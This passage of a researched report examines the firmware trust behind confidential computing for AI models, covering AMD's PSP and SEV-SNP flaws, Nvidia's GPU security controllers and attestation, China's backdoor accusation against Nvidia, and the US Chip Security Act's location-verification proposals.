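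AMD's security bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) covers a physical attack that could let someone run code on the PSP. AMD considers physical attacks to be outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of dangers the product is meant to resist, but released protections anyway. A threat model that excludes physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider's physical security, but of little use to a state whose rival owns the data center.

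| Flaw | Affected server chips | State of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft of 2019 | Zen 1 (Naples) | AMD fixed the firmware, but the chips accept the old version and stolen keys remain valid; a full repair needs new silicon |
| Voltage attack of 2021 | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | No repair in 2021; the boot ROM can't be changed |
| RMPocalypse | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | AMD released firmware fixes in October 2025 |
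| Fabricked | Shown on Zen 5; AMD also lists Zen 3 and Zen 4 | AMD released firmware updates, with an advisory in April 2026 |
| BREAKFAST | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD acknowledged the flaw and assigned two vulnerability numbers; the researchers propose temporary fixes and a deeper redesign |
| Physical attack in the August 2026 bulletin | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | AMD released firmware protections from November 2025 |

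Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the update for Fabricked. Customers can partly check this themselves, because attestation reports list firmware versions and SEV-SNP's keys depend on those versions. For the physical attack, AMD also identifies a bit in the platform information that marks updated servers. AMD notes that the Zen 3 update did not change the boot loader's version number, so a customer who checks only that number could miss the update.

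Fixes take time to reach servers. In a bulletin covering many PSP and SEV flaws, AMD (2024) tells owners to get the BIOS update from their computer's manufacturer.

### What AMD's source code lets outsiders check

In July 2017 AMD ruled out publishing the PSP's code, despite requests from customers and enthusiasts. It partly reversed this decision six years later. AMD (2023) announced in a press release that it had published the source code of SEV and that customers could now "thoroughly review the technology". In the same release, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft more accurately welcomed the publication of "portions" of the firmware.

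The release covers the program that carries out SEV commands on fourth-generation Epyc processors, known as Genoa or Zen 4. AMD labels the repository *SEV FW source corresponds to Genoa SEV FW version 1.55.25*, which ties the code to a single firmware version. The licence lets people read the code, change it and use it with AMD hardware, but AMD does not accept contributions. A changed version would not run on a normal chip, because the PSP accepts only firmware that AMD has signed.

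An outsider can use the code to see how the SEV program is meant to handle a launch, enforce a customer's policy or set up the reverse map table, and then test whether a chip behaves that way. For example, comments in the code described a barrier at the x86 cores during the table's set-up, but Schlüter and Shinde found in experiments that no such barrier was active. They could not find out why, because the SEV program asks the PSP's operating system to create the barrier and AMD has not published that system.

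It is harder to check that the published source matches the signed firmware. The usual method is a reproducible build, in which an outsider compiles the source and gets the same file as the vendor, apart from the signature. This requires the complete source and the vendor's compiler settings. Schlüter and Shinde tried only to work out where one data structure would be in memory, and even that was unreliable because some definitions were incomplete and they did not know AMD's settings. Nobody outside AMD appears to have shown that the published source produces the signed file.

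The published code was also out of date. A Zen 5 server that Schlüter and Shinde tested in 2025 ran version 1.55.44, 19 updates later than the published version.

| Part | Source code | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Not published | Copies extracted from Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips in 2021 |
| PSP operating system | Not published | Compiled code, which researchers had to decrypt on Zen 3 |
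| SEV program for Zen 4 | Published for version 1.55.25 | The source, but no proof that it matches the signed file |
| SEV program for Zen 3 and Zen 5 | Not published | Compiled code for Zen 3, and behaviour in experiments |
| Start-up code for the x86 cores | AMD is replacing its closed code with an open-source project, openSIL | Most of openSIL's design, but not how it initialises memory |

openSIL runs on the x86 cores and is outside SEV's trusted computing base, so it does not make the PSP any less closed. Even a perfect match between source and firmware would leave a gap in attestation. A report gives the firmware's version number but not a hash of its code, so a distant customer could not tell two different files apart if AMD had signed both with the same number. The hash-based keys that Buhren, Jacob and colleagues proposed would help, provided that the boot ROM was sound.

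Still, the source code has made outside research easier. For Fabricked, Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because the mechanism was proprietary and undocumented. They could study AMD's because they had documentation, open-source code and firmware they could analyse. So the larger number of published attacks on SEV-SNP may partly reflect AMD's greater openness, and is not good evidence that Intel's design is safer.

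Researchers also report less dramatic mistakes. In *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities*, AMD credits an outside researcher with two flaws, one of which could let a privileged attacker see old data from other customers' virtual machines. AMD fixed both with firmware updates. Researchers might similarly discover a hidden function in the published program, but one in the PSP's operating system would be much harder to find.

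### Whether an owner can switch the PSP off

No one has publicly shown a setting on AMD chips that halts the PSP early in start-up, as the HAP bit halts most of Intel's Management Engine. In December 2017, reports appeared of a new BIOS option to disable the PSP on some AMD boards. The option cannot disable the PSP completely, because the BIOS runs on the x86 cores, which start only after the PSP has run its boot ROM, loaded its operating system and prepared main memory.

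The option therefore can't prevent the PSP from running. It appears to switch off the BIOS's driver for the PSP and services that depend on it, such as the firmware TPM. This may be worthwhile for an owner who doesn't use those services, since it removes some of the ways software can send commands to the PSP. But it doesn't remove the PSP's access to memory, and it isn't evidence that the PSP's firmware has stopped.

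Owners also cannot disable the PSP by deleting its firmware. On the first-generation Epyc chips that Buhren and colleagues tested, the machine reset if both copies of the PSP's operating system had been altered. Intel's Management Engine also needs the first stages of its firmware, but a tool called me_cleaner can delete most of the rest. No comparable tool for AMD is widely known.

Owners who use SEV need to keep the PSP running because it creates every protected virtual machine and signs every attestation report. They can choose which firmware version to accept, but every version comes from AMD.

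## The security controllers inside Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

An AI model in a protected virtual machine depends on the GPU's firmware as well as AMD's or Intel's, because most of its calculations run on a GPU. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contain several management processors, small security controllers that start the GPU, hold its keys and run firmware that Nvidia has signed. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, they also operate a confidential mode that extends the CPU's enclave to the GPU. Nvidia opened this mode to early users in July 2023 and released it generally in February 2024.

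### Why an AI enclave needs a trusted GPU

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a virtual machine's memory on the CPU side and treat attached devices as untrusted. This works for disks and network cards because they only store or carry data, so the virtual machine can encrypt the data first and the device never needs the key. A GPU, however, has to calculate with the data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory before the GPU can use them.

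In ordinary mode, whoever administers the host (the server's operating system and hypervisor) can read the GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. Someone with physical access can also record the traffic on that connection. In the test between two rival states, the operator could therefore read the owner's weights as soon as the enclave sent them to the GPU.

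In confidential mode, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data that crosses PCIe, and a firewall inside the GPU keeps the host out of most of the GPU's memory and control registers. The mode also needs a CPU enclave. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), specifies an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP.

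The protected virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the session keys, so an attacker who breaks into it also gains control of the GPU's work. The recent attacks on SEV-SNP would therefore threaten a model's weights even if Nvidia's chip had no flaw. Users of confidential mode must trust Nvidia's hardware and firmware as well as the CPU vendor's.

### Falcon cores and their successors

Nvidia's GPUs have long contained microcontrollers called Falcon cores. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, they handle secure firmware tasks, initialisation and power management. Each has separate memories for instructions and data, and can copy data to and from the GPU's memory and the computer's main memory. A hardware unit limits which memory these transfers can reach.

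Falcon code runs at different privilege levels. Code in "heavy secure" mode has access to "pretty much everything on the chip", and the hardware checks its signature. Code in the "light secure" and "non-secure" modes has fewer privileges, and heavy-secure code normally has to load it. This description covers chips up to the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. The kernel developers expect most of it to apply to later designs, but warn that anything may change.

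Three controllers handle most security tasks on Hopper. All three use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement, but Nvidia keeps their firmware closed.

| Controller | Main work | How its firmware arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first, checks the GSP's first firmware, gives access to the GPU's settings | Boot ROM in the silicon, with further firmware in flash memory |
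| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises and manages the GPU, agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine | Two signed binary files that come with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, checks and decrypts commands, wipes memory after use | Unknown |

Separate hardware units called copy engines move large amounts of data in and out of the GPU, encrypting or decrypting it on the way. SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but, unlike the GSP and the copy engines, cannot encrypt, so its replies to the driver travel unprotected.

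### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

When an Ampere GPU starts, it runs a signed program stored in its flash memory, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. This program runs on the GSP at the highest privilege level, prepares memory and loads firmware onto other controllers. The driver then loads another heavy-secure program onto SEC2, where it checks and starts the GSP's main firmware.

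Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, use a simpler sequence, which the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out:

1. The FSP starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the main CPU.
2. The driver repeatedly reads a register until it shows that the FSP has finished its own secure start-up.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of a small firmware image, the FMC. The message includes a hash of the image, a public key and a signature, along with settings for the GSP.
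4. The FSP checks the image and starts it.
5. The FMC checks and starts GSP-RM, the resource manager that then runs on the GSP.

The public key in the third step comes from the driver, which an attacker might control. The FSP presumably compares this key with a value fixed in the chip, as Intel's boot ROM does with Intel's key, but the documentation does not describe such a check. The meaning of the abbreviation FMC is also uncertain. The kernel developers expand it as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code", meaning the first code that Nvidia can still change after manufacture. The second expansion better describes what the FMC does.

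Some boards have another chip, an external root of trust, that starts before the FSP. A contributor to the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* explains that this chip controls the flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's boot ROM checks it again. Gu and colleagues identify the chip as Microchip's CEC1736, so the owner of such a board also has to trust Microchip.

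Nvidia signs both GSP images and distributes them only in compiled form. Gu and colleagues found the FMC as a binary archive inside the source code of Nvidia's driver. GSP-RM is a separate binary file that the driver installs in a system directory. Nvidia can therefore replace both images with an ordinary driver update. The researchers could not find out how SEC2 receives its firmware or how Nvidia updates it.

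SEC2's part in the start-up is also unclear. The kernel documentation gives SEC2 no role in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell. But a later version of the study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys conference, 2026), reports that Nvidia's driver code suggests SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onward. Nvidia may support both routes.

Software can also use the FSP to change some of the GPU's settings without installing new firmware. These settings, which the kernel developers call "knobs", include confidential mode, memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Each knob has one value for the current session and another that applies after later restarts. The knobs are a disclosed means of control, and the documented way to change them is through messages from the computer's own driver. They are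 not evidence for the remote kill switch that China has accused Nvidia of building.

### What the open-source driver reveals

Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel-mode driver, its driver for memory shared between CPU and GPU, and its attestation software, nvTrust. It does not publish the source code of the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver, through which AI programs use the GPU, or of the controllers' firmware.

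Outsiders can learn from the open code how the virtual machine communicates with the GPU. The driver and the GSP use an industry protocol called SPDM to agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys. The copy engines use 32 of these, and the GSP and SEC2 use six each. Each copy engine has separate keys for data going to and from the GPU, and for ordinary programs and the kernel. The engines use counters that change with each message, so an attacker cannot replay old messages.

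The open code reveals much less about the GPU's internals, because Nvidia has moved initialisation and resource management from the driver to the GSP. The driver sends a request, and closed firmware carries it out. Writing a new driver does not remove the need for closed firmware. Nova-core, an open-source driver in the Linux kernel, also has to pass Nvidia's signed firmware to the FSP.

An owner can therefore read and change the driver's requests but not the program that receives them. AMD, by contrast, has published part of the PSP's firmware.

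### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers could examine

Gu and colleagues work at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Their test server had eight H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and they assigned one GPU to each protected virtual machine they tested.

The researchers added monitoring code to Nvidia's open drivers to follow commands and keys through the software. CUDA was harder because its source is closed. It relies on OpenSSL, a public encryption library, so they substituted a modified copy that recorded each encryption call. They also used 1,588 command codes from Nvidia's development kit to interpret messages to the GSP, and copied memory from the hypervisor to see what a hostile operator would see.

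None of these methods gave the researchers access to the firmware inside the GPU. To describe it, they compared their observations with Nvidia's patents, a white paper, a talk and the forum thread. Much of what they report about SEC2 comes from the patents, which are weak evidence of how a product works because companies word patent claims broadly to cover many designs. The findings about messages between the driver and the GPU are therefore more reliable than the account of what each controller does.

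One experiment tested the firewall directly. The host reaches the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte range of addresses, and the researchers read all of it in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads in total. They did this in ordinary mode and in confidential mode. The 2025 version describes two H100s, one in each mode, while the 2026 version describes a single H100 in both modes. The results are identical:

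| Result of a read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Roughly 333,000 fields returned values in ordinary mode but only 1,042 did in confidential mode, evidently because the firewall hides the rest. A zero could mean that a field is protected or that it is unused, which makes the GPU harder for an attacker to map.

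Nvidia has left some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but has not published a list explaining them. Gu and colleagues linked one of the exposed values to a buffer for memory errors and judged the risk from it to be low. They asked Nvidia to explain the others and why the host needs them. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones the host could write to. Nobody has shown that any of the 1,042 values lets an operator into protected memory.

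### What a hostile operator can still learn

The GPU cannot read a protected virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer, a shared area that the host can also read and alter. The virtual machine encrypts or signs the data before placing it there. Gu and colleagues found leaks in most of the six kinds of traffic they identified through such buffers.

| Traffic | Protection | What remains exposed |
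|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Queue positions and message headers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted | Signs of a transfer's size, from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | The fact that a new fault has occurred |
| Commands for shared CPU and GPU memory | Encrypted, or signed when they go to SEC2 | SEC2's queue positions and completion signals |
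| Commands to wipe memory | Signed | The commands and SEC2's completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Apparently encrypted | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The driver encrypts the contents of each command it sends to the GSP but leaves the header readable. A table in the staging buffer lists where each part of the queue is, and its first entry is its own address, so a hostile host can find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with that page's own address. The host can then locate the current command and read how many queue elements it occupies. If the command occupies more than one, the host can infer its type from that number with high accuracy.

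The host can also change the markers that show which command to read next. Gu and colleagues think this might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they did not report carrying out such an attack. The host still could not write a command of its own, because it lacks the key.

The timing result comes from 4,394 memory transfers that the researchers recorded between a virtual machine's start and shutdown. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of each request accounted for most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An operator who watches the queue could guess the size of a transfer from this difference, and perhaps what the virtual machine is doing. The researchers recommend making all such requests take the same time or adding random delays.

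Because SEC2 cannot encrypt, the signal it sends when it finishes wiping memory is unprotected, and the host can alter it. The researchers also found that the host could redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, although SEC2 should still reject any command without a valid signature. In 2025 they classed this as a way to stop the GPU from working, which confidential mode does not try to prevent. By 2026 they had concluded that the redirection might partly undermine the correct execution of commands.

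These findings would help an operator study a workload, but they do not expose a model's weights. The larger uncertainty is about CUDA, which handles the weights and the user's data. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the right keys and call encryption functions, but had to infer the rest from what a secure design would require. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Neither version of the study includes a reply from Nvidia, and there appears to be no public one.

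### Why firmware with full privileges matters

AMD and Intel processors encrypt a protected virtual machine's main memory, whereas the H100 protects its own memory with access rules. About 90 per cent of the H100's memory can become a protected region, which the firewall stops the host from accessing. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside the region. The copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first.

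Nvidia chose this design because the H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside without destroying the chip. Nvidia excludes physical attacks of this kind from its threat model, along with attacks that only stop the machine from working. The choice is reasonable for a cloud customer. But a state that holds a rival's model on its own premises has far more time and money for a physical attack than an ordinary criminal. Nobody has published a successful one against an H100.

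The access rules are also only as trustworthy as the code that can change them. If heavy-secure privileges on Hopper resemble those on Ampere, a malicious program running with them could read the unencrypted weights and perhaps copy them to the unprotected part of the GPU's memory, where the host could collect them. An ordinary attacker would need Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the firmware to run such a program, but Nvidia could sign one itself.

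Encrypting the GPU's memory would help against someone who taps the memory connections, but much less against the vendor. The compute engines need unencrypted data, so some part of the chip must hold the keys, and privileged firmware might be able to use them, as a compromised PSP can on AMD's servers.

A cloud provider can detach a GPU from one customer's virtual machine and assign it to another's, so any data left in memory would be readable. During a reset, SEC2 therefore erases the memory and the session keys before the host can read the memory again. Customers cannot inspect the firmware that does this.

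### What changes with Blackwell and Rubin

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. Nvidia's multi-GPU mode for Hopper assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine, but leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. An operator who managed to tap those links could read data that the same GPUs encrypt when sending it over PCIe.

Blackwell can also encrypt NVLink traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which a virtual machine uses up to eight Blackwell GPUs with this encryption. Software support has taken longer than the hardware. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list single-GPU modes for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, but an eight-GPU mode only for Hopper (NVIDIA, 2025).

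Blackwell's hardware also supports direct encryption of the PCIe connection, which would let the GPU exchange data with the virtual machine's private memory without a staging buffer. This would remove many of the places where Gu and colleagues found leaks, but the CPU and any switch between it and the GPU must also support the method. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that the first Linux support for PCIe encryption arrived in February 2026.

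The newer Vera Rubin generation extends confidential mode to a whole rack of GPUs and CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Rubin encrypts data travelling between these chips. This improves protection for models too large for one server and makes attacks harder for an operator with physical access. The owner still depends just as much on the firmware at either end of each link.

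### Flaws in Nvidia's software and firmware

Most of the recent flaws that have attracted attention are in Nvidia's drivers. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that in May 2026 Nvidia fixed 14 vulnerabilities in products including its Tesla data-centre line. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of ten. The driver could keep using memory after releasing it, which might let an attacker run code or steal data.

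CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) describes another driver flaw from that month, which could give a user improper access to the GPU's resources. CISA recorded no exploitation of it. A third flaw is closer to those in Intel's engine. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24262*, a privileged attacker could make the system firmware of the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, write beyond the end of a memory area. The flaw's severity score was 8.2.

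None of these three is a flaw in a data-centre GPU's FSP, GSP or SEC2. The driver flaws still matter for an enclave, because the driver runs inside the protected virtual machine and negotiates the keys. A hostile program in that virtual machine might exploit one, but the host cannot simply run a program there.

The lack of a famous attack on the three controllers is weak evidence that they are secure. Researchers learned most about Intel's and AMD's management processors after copying the boot ROMs and running their own code on the processors. Gu and colleagues did neither on the H100, so their tests could have missed a similar flaw.

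Nvidia's attestation report identifies the driver and firmware versions, so once Nvidia fixes a flaw, customers can refuse to use a GPU that lacks the fix.

### Who signs the attestation, and who can check it

Nvidia's sources differ on which controller signs the report. Its patents name SEC2 and describe it as having exclusive access to the GPU's identity key. A 2023 Nvidia talk named the FSP. In the forum thread, a contributor whom Gu and colleagues identify as an Nvidia engineer writes that an isolated part of the GSP's firmware signs it. The H100's certificates support the contributor's account, because the GPU identity certificate refers to the GSP's boot ROM.

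Gu and colleagues consider the difference between SEC2 and the FSP unimportant for security, because customers must trust both anyway. That is true for a customer who simply relies on Nvidia, but a state that wants to know which firmware could forge a report needs a definite answer.

The usual check of a GPU works as follows:

1. A verifier program in the protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the last of these, Nvidia's root certificate, with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one.
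2. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of firmware and settings.
4. The verifier downloads the expected values for that driver and GPU firmware from another Nvidia server, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the report.
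5. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs may run.

Unlike AMD's reports, Nvidia's include hashes of the firmware, so if Nvidia signed two different files under one version number, their hashes would differ. According to the 2026 version of the study, the GPU also derives its attestation key partly from firmware measurements, which resembles the fix that Buhren, Jacob and colleagues proposed for AMD. The 2025 version mentioned only measurements of the chip's security fuses at this step, so the exact protection is uncertain.

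Anyone can run the verifier, because nvTrust is open source, but the usual procedure contacts Nvidia twice. A customer could in principle avoid contacting Nvidia by keeping copies of the root certificate and the expected values. Nvidia has signed the values, so a saved copy is as trustworthy as a fresh download, but an offline customer would not learn of certificates that Nvidia revoked after the copies were saved.

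Offline attestation does not require Nvidia's servers, but it still requires trust in Nvidia. Nvidia's certificate identifies the GPU as genuine, and Nvidia's list defines which firmware is acceptable. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that attestation confirms that hardware vendors "did the right thing". It can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but it would not detect a hidden function in that firmware.

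Nvidia's servers also give the company some power over customers who use the standard procedure. Nvidia could make the check fail by revoking a GPU's certificate or withholding the expected values, which would leave the customer without proof that the GPU is safe for confidential work. The GPU could still run in ordinary mode.

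## China's accusation against Nvidia and the American plans to track chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a Hopper-generation GPU. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American limits on chip exports. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 anyway, then lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Meanwhile, members of the US Congress were proposing to make chip companies verify the location of their exported chips.

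### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator asserts that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips have come to light. It notes that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

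The regulator did not name the experts, identify a component or describe a test. It does not appear to have published any technical evidence since.

The regulator may have been relying on press reports. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was preparing a bill on advanced chips. Foster wanted the government to require that the chips be tracked after sale and that unlicensed ones be prevented from starting. Experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. This gave the regulator some basis for its claim about tracking but much less for its claim about remote shutdown, because Foster was proposing a new rule, not describing something Nvidia's chips already did.

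The American proposals are ambiguous evidence about whether exported GPUs can already be tracked. If the US government could already locate every one, Congress would have little reason to pass a law about it. But the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, proposed exploring "new and existing location verification features", and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect from the word "existing" that some chips already had them.

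Beijing also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. American officials had said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 in China rose sharply after these remarks. The regulator's concern may still have been sincere, but because of these other motives, the summons alone is weak evidence of a technical discovery.

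A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a company of Nvidia's size. A formal cybersecurity review was the larger threat, because failing one would subject the H20 to the same restrictions as Micron's memory chips. The body that summoned Nvidia runs these reviews, while the association that called for a review of Intel in 2024 had no power to order one.

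The regulator does not appear to have announced the result of its inquiry. China's later decisions on purchases suggest that it did not treat Nvidia's chips as unusable. In January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip of the same generation. Officials who had found a working kill switch in the H20 would have had good reason to refuse, though they might have accepted the risk because Chinese companies needed the computing power.

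By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China under its American licences and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives these figures but does not connect the halt in sales with the backdoor accusation.

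### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons. On 5 August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., followed with a longer post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published it in English and Chinese.

Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The words "should not" were directed at Washington. He argued that any control built permanently into a chip creates a single point of failure, which criminals or hostile states would eventually find. His example was the Clipper chip of the 1990s, in which researchers found basic flaws. He compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

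He also anticipated the objection that smartphones have features for finding or wiping a lost phone. He replied that those features are optional software that the user controls. Zdziarski's definition of a backdoor supports this distinction, since the phone's owner knows about the feature and has agreed to it.

Nvidia's denial is categorical, and proof that it was false would badly hurt the company. But outsiders cannot check it because the GPU's firmware is closed. The post also focuses on controls built into the hardware. Even if the chip has no kill switch, Nvidia could add one later through a driver update, if customers installed it.

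### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a version on 15 May, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Foster was among the House sponsors. The House bill required makers of AI chips to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

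The sponsors wanted to stop smuggling to China. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia usually imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By 3 December 2026 he had changed his position and told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

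The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central definition, under which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The bill lists about four types, from which the Commerce Department chooses. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. Another is a "ping", a message that the chip must answer so that the sender can time the reply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds declarations by companies to the list.

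The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are already feasible. An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip if the department decided that site visits were enough. The department has up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version.

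Descriptions of the bill differ on kill switches. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said that the 2025 version left open the possibility of further security measures, including remote kill switches. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies to critics that the bill does not call for kill switches, GPS tracking or geofencing (restricting a device to a set area).

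These statements are compatible, because a law can allow a measure without requiring it. The mandate in the committee's version supports the foundation on the main point, since it concerns verifying whether a chip has been diverted, which an exporter can do without being able to switch the chip off. A foreign buyer would still care about what the law allows, because the Commerce Department could tighten its rules after the buyer had paid for the chips.

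### Arguments over the bill

Nvidia and its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, say the bill would make American chips less trustworthy and that the technology is not ready. The association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of the technology's feasibility first. They warned that the requirements might cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling.

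Supporters answer that the technology exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. The industry wants the technology validated at global scale before Congress requires it, and the Fund objects that the industry also opposes the deployment that would validate it. This is a fair objection to waiting indefinitely, but a prototype on a few chips may still behave differently from a system covering hundreds of thousands, some of them held by people trying to cheat it.

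Critics also disputed the original 180-day deadline, noting that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute-security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documentation describes a key already embedded in its processors that could support location checks. If so, existing chips might need only new firmware or software. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that Nvidia could have such a system working in as little as six months.

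The security argument in Reber's post is stronger against some mechanisms than others. A secret channel through which an official could command a GPU would be the kind of weakness he describes, because anyone who discovered it could use it too. An inventory of serial numbers creates no such channel. The argument has some force against timing a signed reply, which exposes a little more of the GPU's software to outside messages but does not need a command that changes what the chip does.

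Critics also fear that tracking will drive foreign buyers to Huawei. They can point to the Chinese summons, in which the regulator cited the American proposals as a reason to distrust chips that did not yet have to comply with them. Supporters such as Dorsey (2026) reply in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the United States has no idea where its most important chips go. Whether buyers switch probably depends on how good the alternatives are, and Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale.

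Rehman supports the bill's aim but finds its enforcement too weak. If inspection dates are predictable, a smuggler can move chips back, or borrow others, before the auditors arrive. Rehman therefore wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. Her criticism concerns the inspection option, which the industry would presumably find easiest to accept.

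The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but lawmakers can still remove individual measures before a vote. The previous year, Nvidia had successfully lobbied them to remove a different chip bill.

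### How the timing of a reply limits a chip's location

Most proposals verify a GPU's location by signal delay, relying on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. GPS would be a poor way to locate a GPU because its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can imitate them.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to produce its answer, then the distance *d* in kilometres between the chip and the landmark cannot exceed

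*d* = 200 × (*t* − *p*) / 2

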